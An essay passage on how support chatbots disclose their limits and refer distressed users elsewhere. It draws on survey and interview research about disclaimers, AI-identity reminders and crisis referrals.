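Developers can try to lower trust where a chatbot doesn't deserve it, most simply by stating its limits. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* reviews research finding that many users wrongly believe US health privacy law covers what they tell a chatbot. A plain sentence could correct that. People also say they want such honesty. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, honesty about uncertainty and limits ranked first among seven qualities, with 4.46 out of 5, and openness about the limits of privacy ranked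 second. Warmth ranked last but still scored 3.99. These are questionnaire answers, though, and people may find honesty harder to value when they are distressed.

Stated limits are useful only if they are consistent. Moylan and Doherty note that Wysa was clear that it could not help in a crisis, but its age limits conflicted. The app's own recommendation was for adults, while its website allowed users from 13 with a parent's permission and Apple's app store listed it as suitable from the age of four.

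A general warning may also do little to stop users from following a tool's advice. Luettgau and colleagues told participants clearly that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution, but three-quarters still followed it. The study had no group that got no warning, so we can't tell whether even more people would have followed the advice without one.

Reminders that the system is a machine address a different mistake. UK AISI warns that people who don't know whether they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information more freely or trust advice too much. Most people who use ChatGPT for support do know, so a reminder would mainly bring that fact to mind. The drawback is that an AI label usually makes people feel less heard, and the Czech woman had to argue her way past such reminders. But Moylan and Doherty cite research on Replika in which some users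 trusted it more because they knew it was an AI.

"I am only an AI" is also a blunt correction, since it lowers trust in the chatbot's good advice as much as in its bad advice. Stating a specific limit would be more useful. If the chatbot told the woman that it couldn't judge from a few messages whether she was depressed, but that a doctor could, she would know what not to rely on it for and could keep talking about her son. She might also still feel more heard than after the general disclaimer, because the limit concerns her situation, but this needs testing.

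Referring users to other people is the most common safeguard, and it carries the clearest risk of making them feel unheard. In interviews by Siddals and colleagues, participants described how scripted referrals could feel like rejection. Varadarajan and colleagues cite other research in which generic referrals took no account of people's circumstances and disrupted the support they had been getting.

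The people who may most need a referral seem to want it least. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to someone who says they are thinking about suicide. Three replies continued the conversation, and three gave crisis resources or handed the person over to a human. They scored the rankings from −3 to +3, with positive scores favouring resources or a handover. The average was 1.30 among people who hadn't had suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those who had, and 0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk. But the most popular reply acknowledged what the person had said and then gave crisis resources, so many people evidently don't see listening and referral as alternatives.

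Nearly nine in ten participants had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, but those who saw such suggestions more often were no more likely to have contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09). Those who saw more suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00). These suggestions may work better, or chatbots may make them mostly to users who have mentioned a friend. Varadarajan and colleagues propose that a chatbot could ask what makes contact difficult and help to write the message. One participant was afraid to tell a professional how bad things were because nobody would look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's, if the hospital admitted them, a problem that a crisis line's number does not solve.
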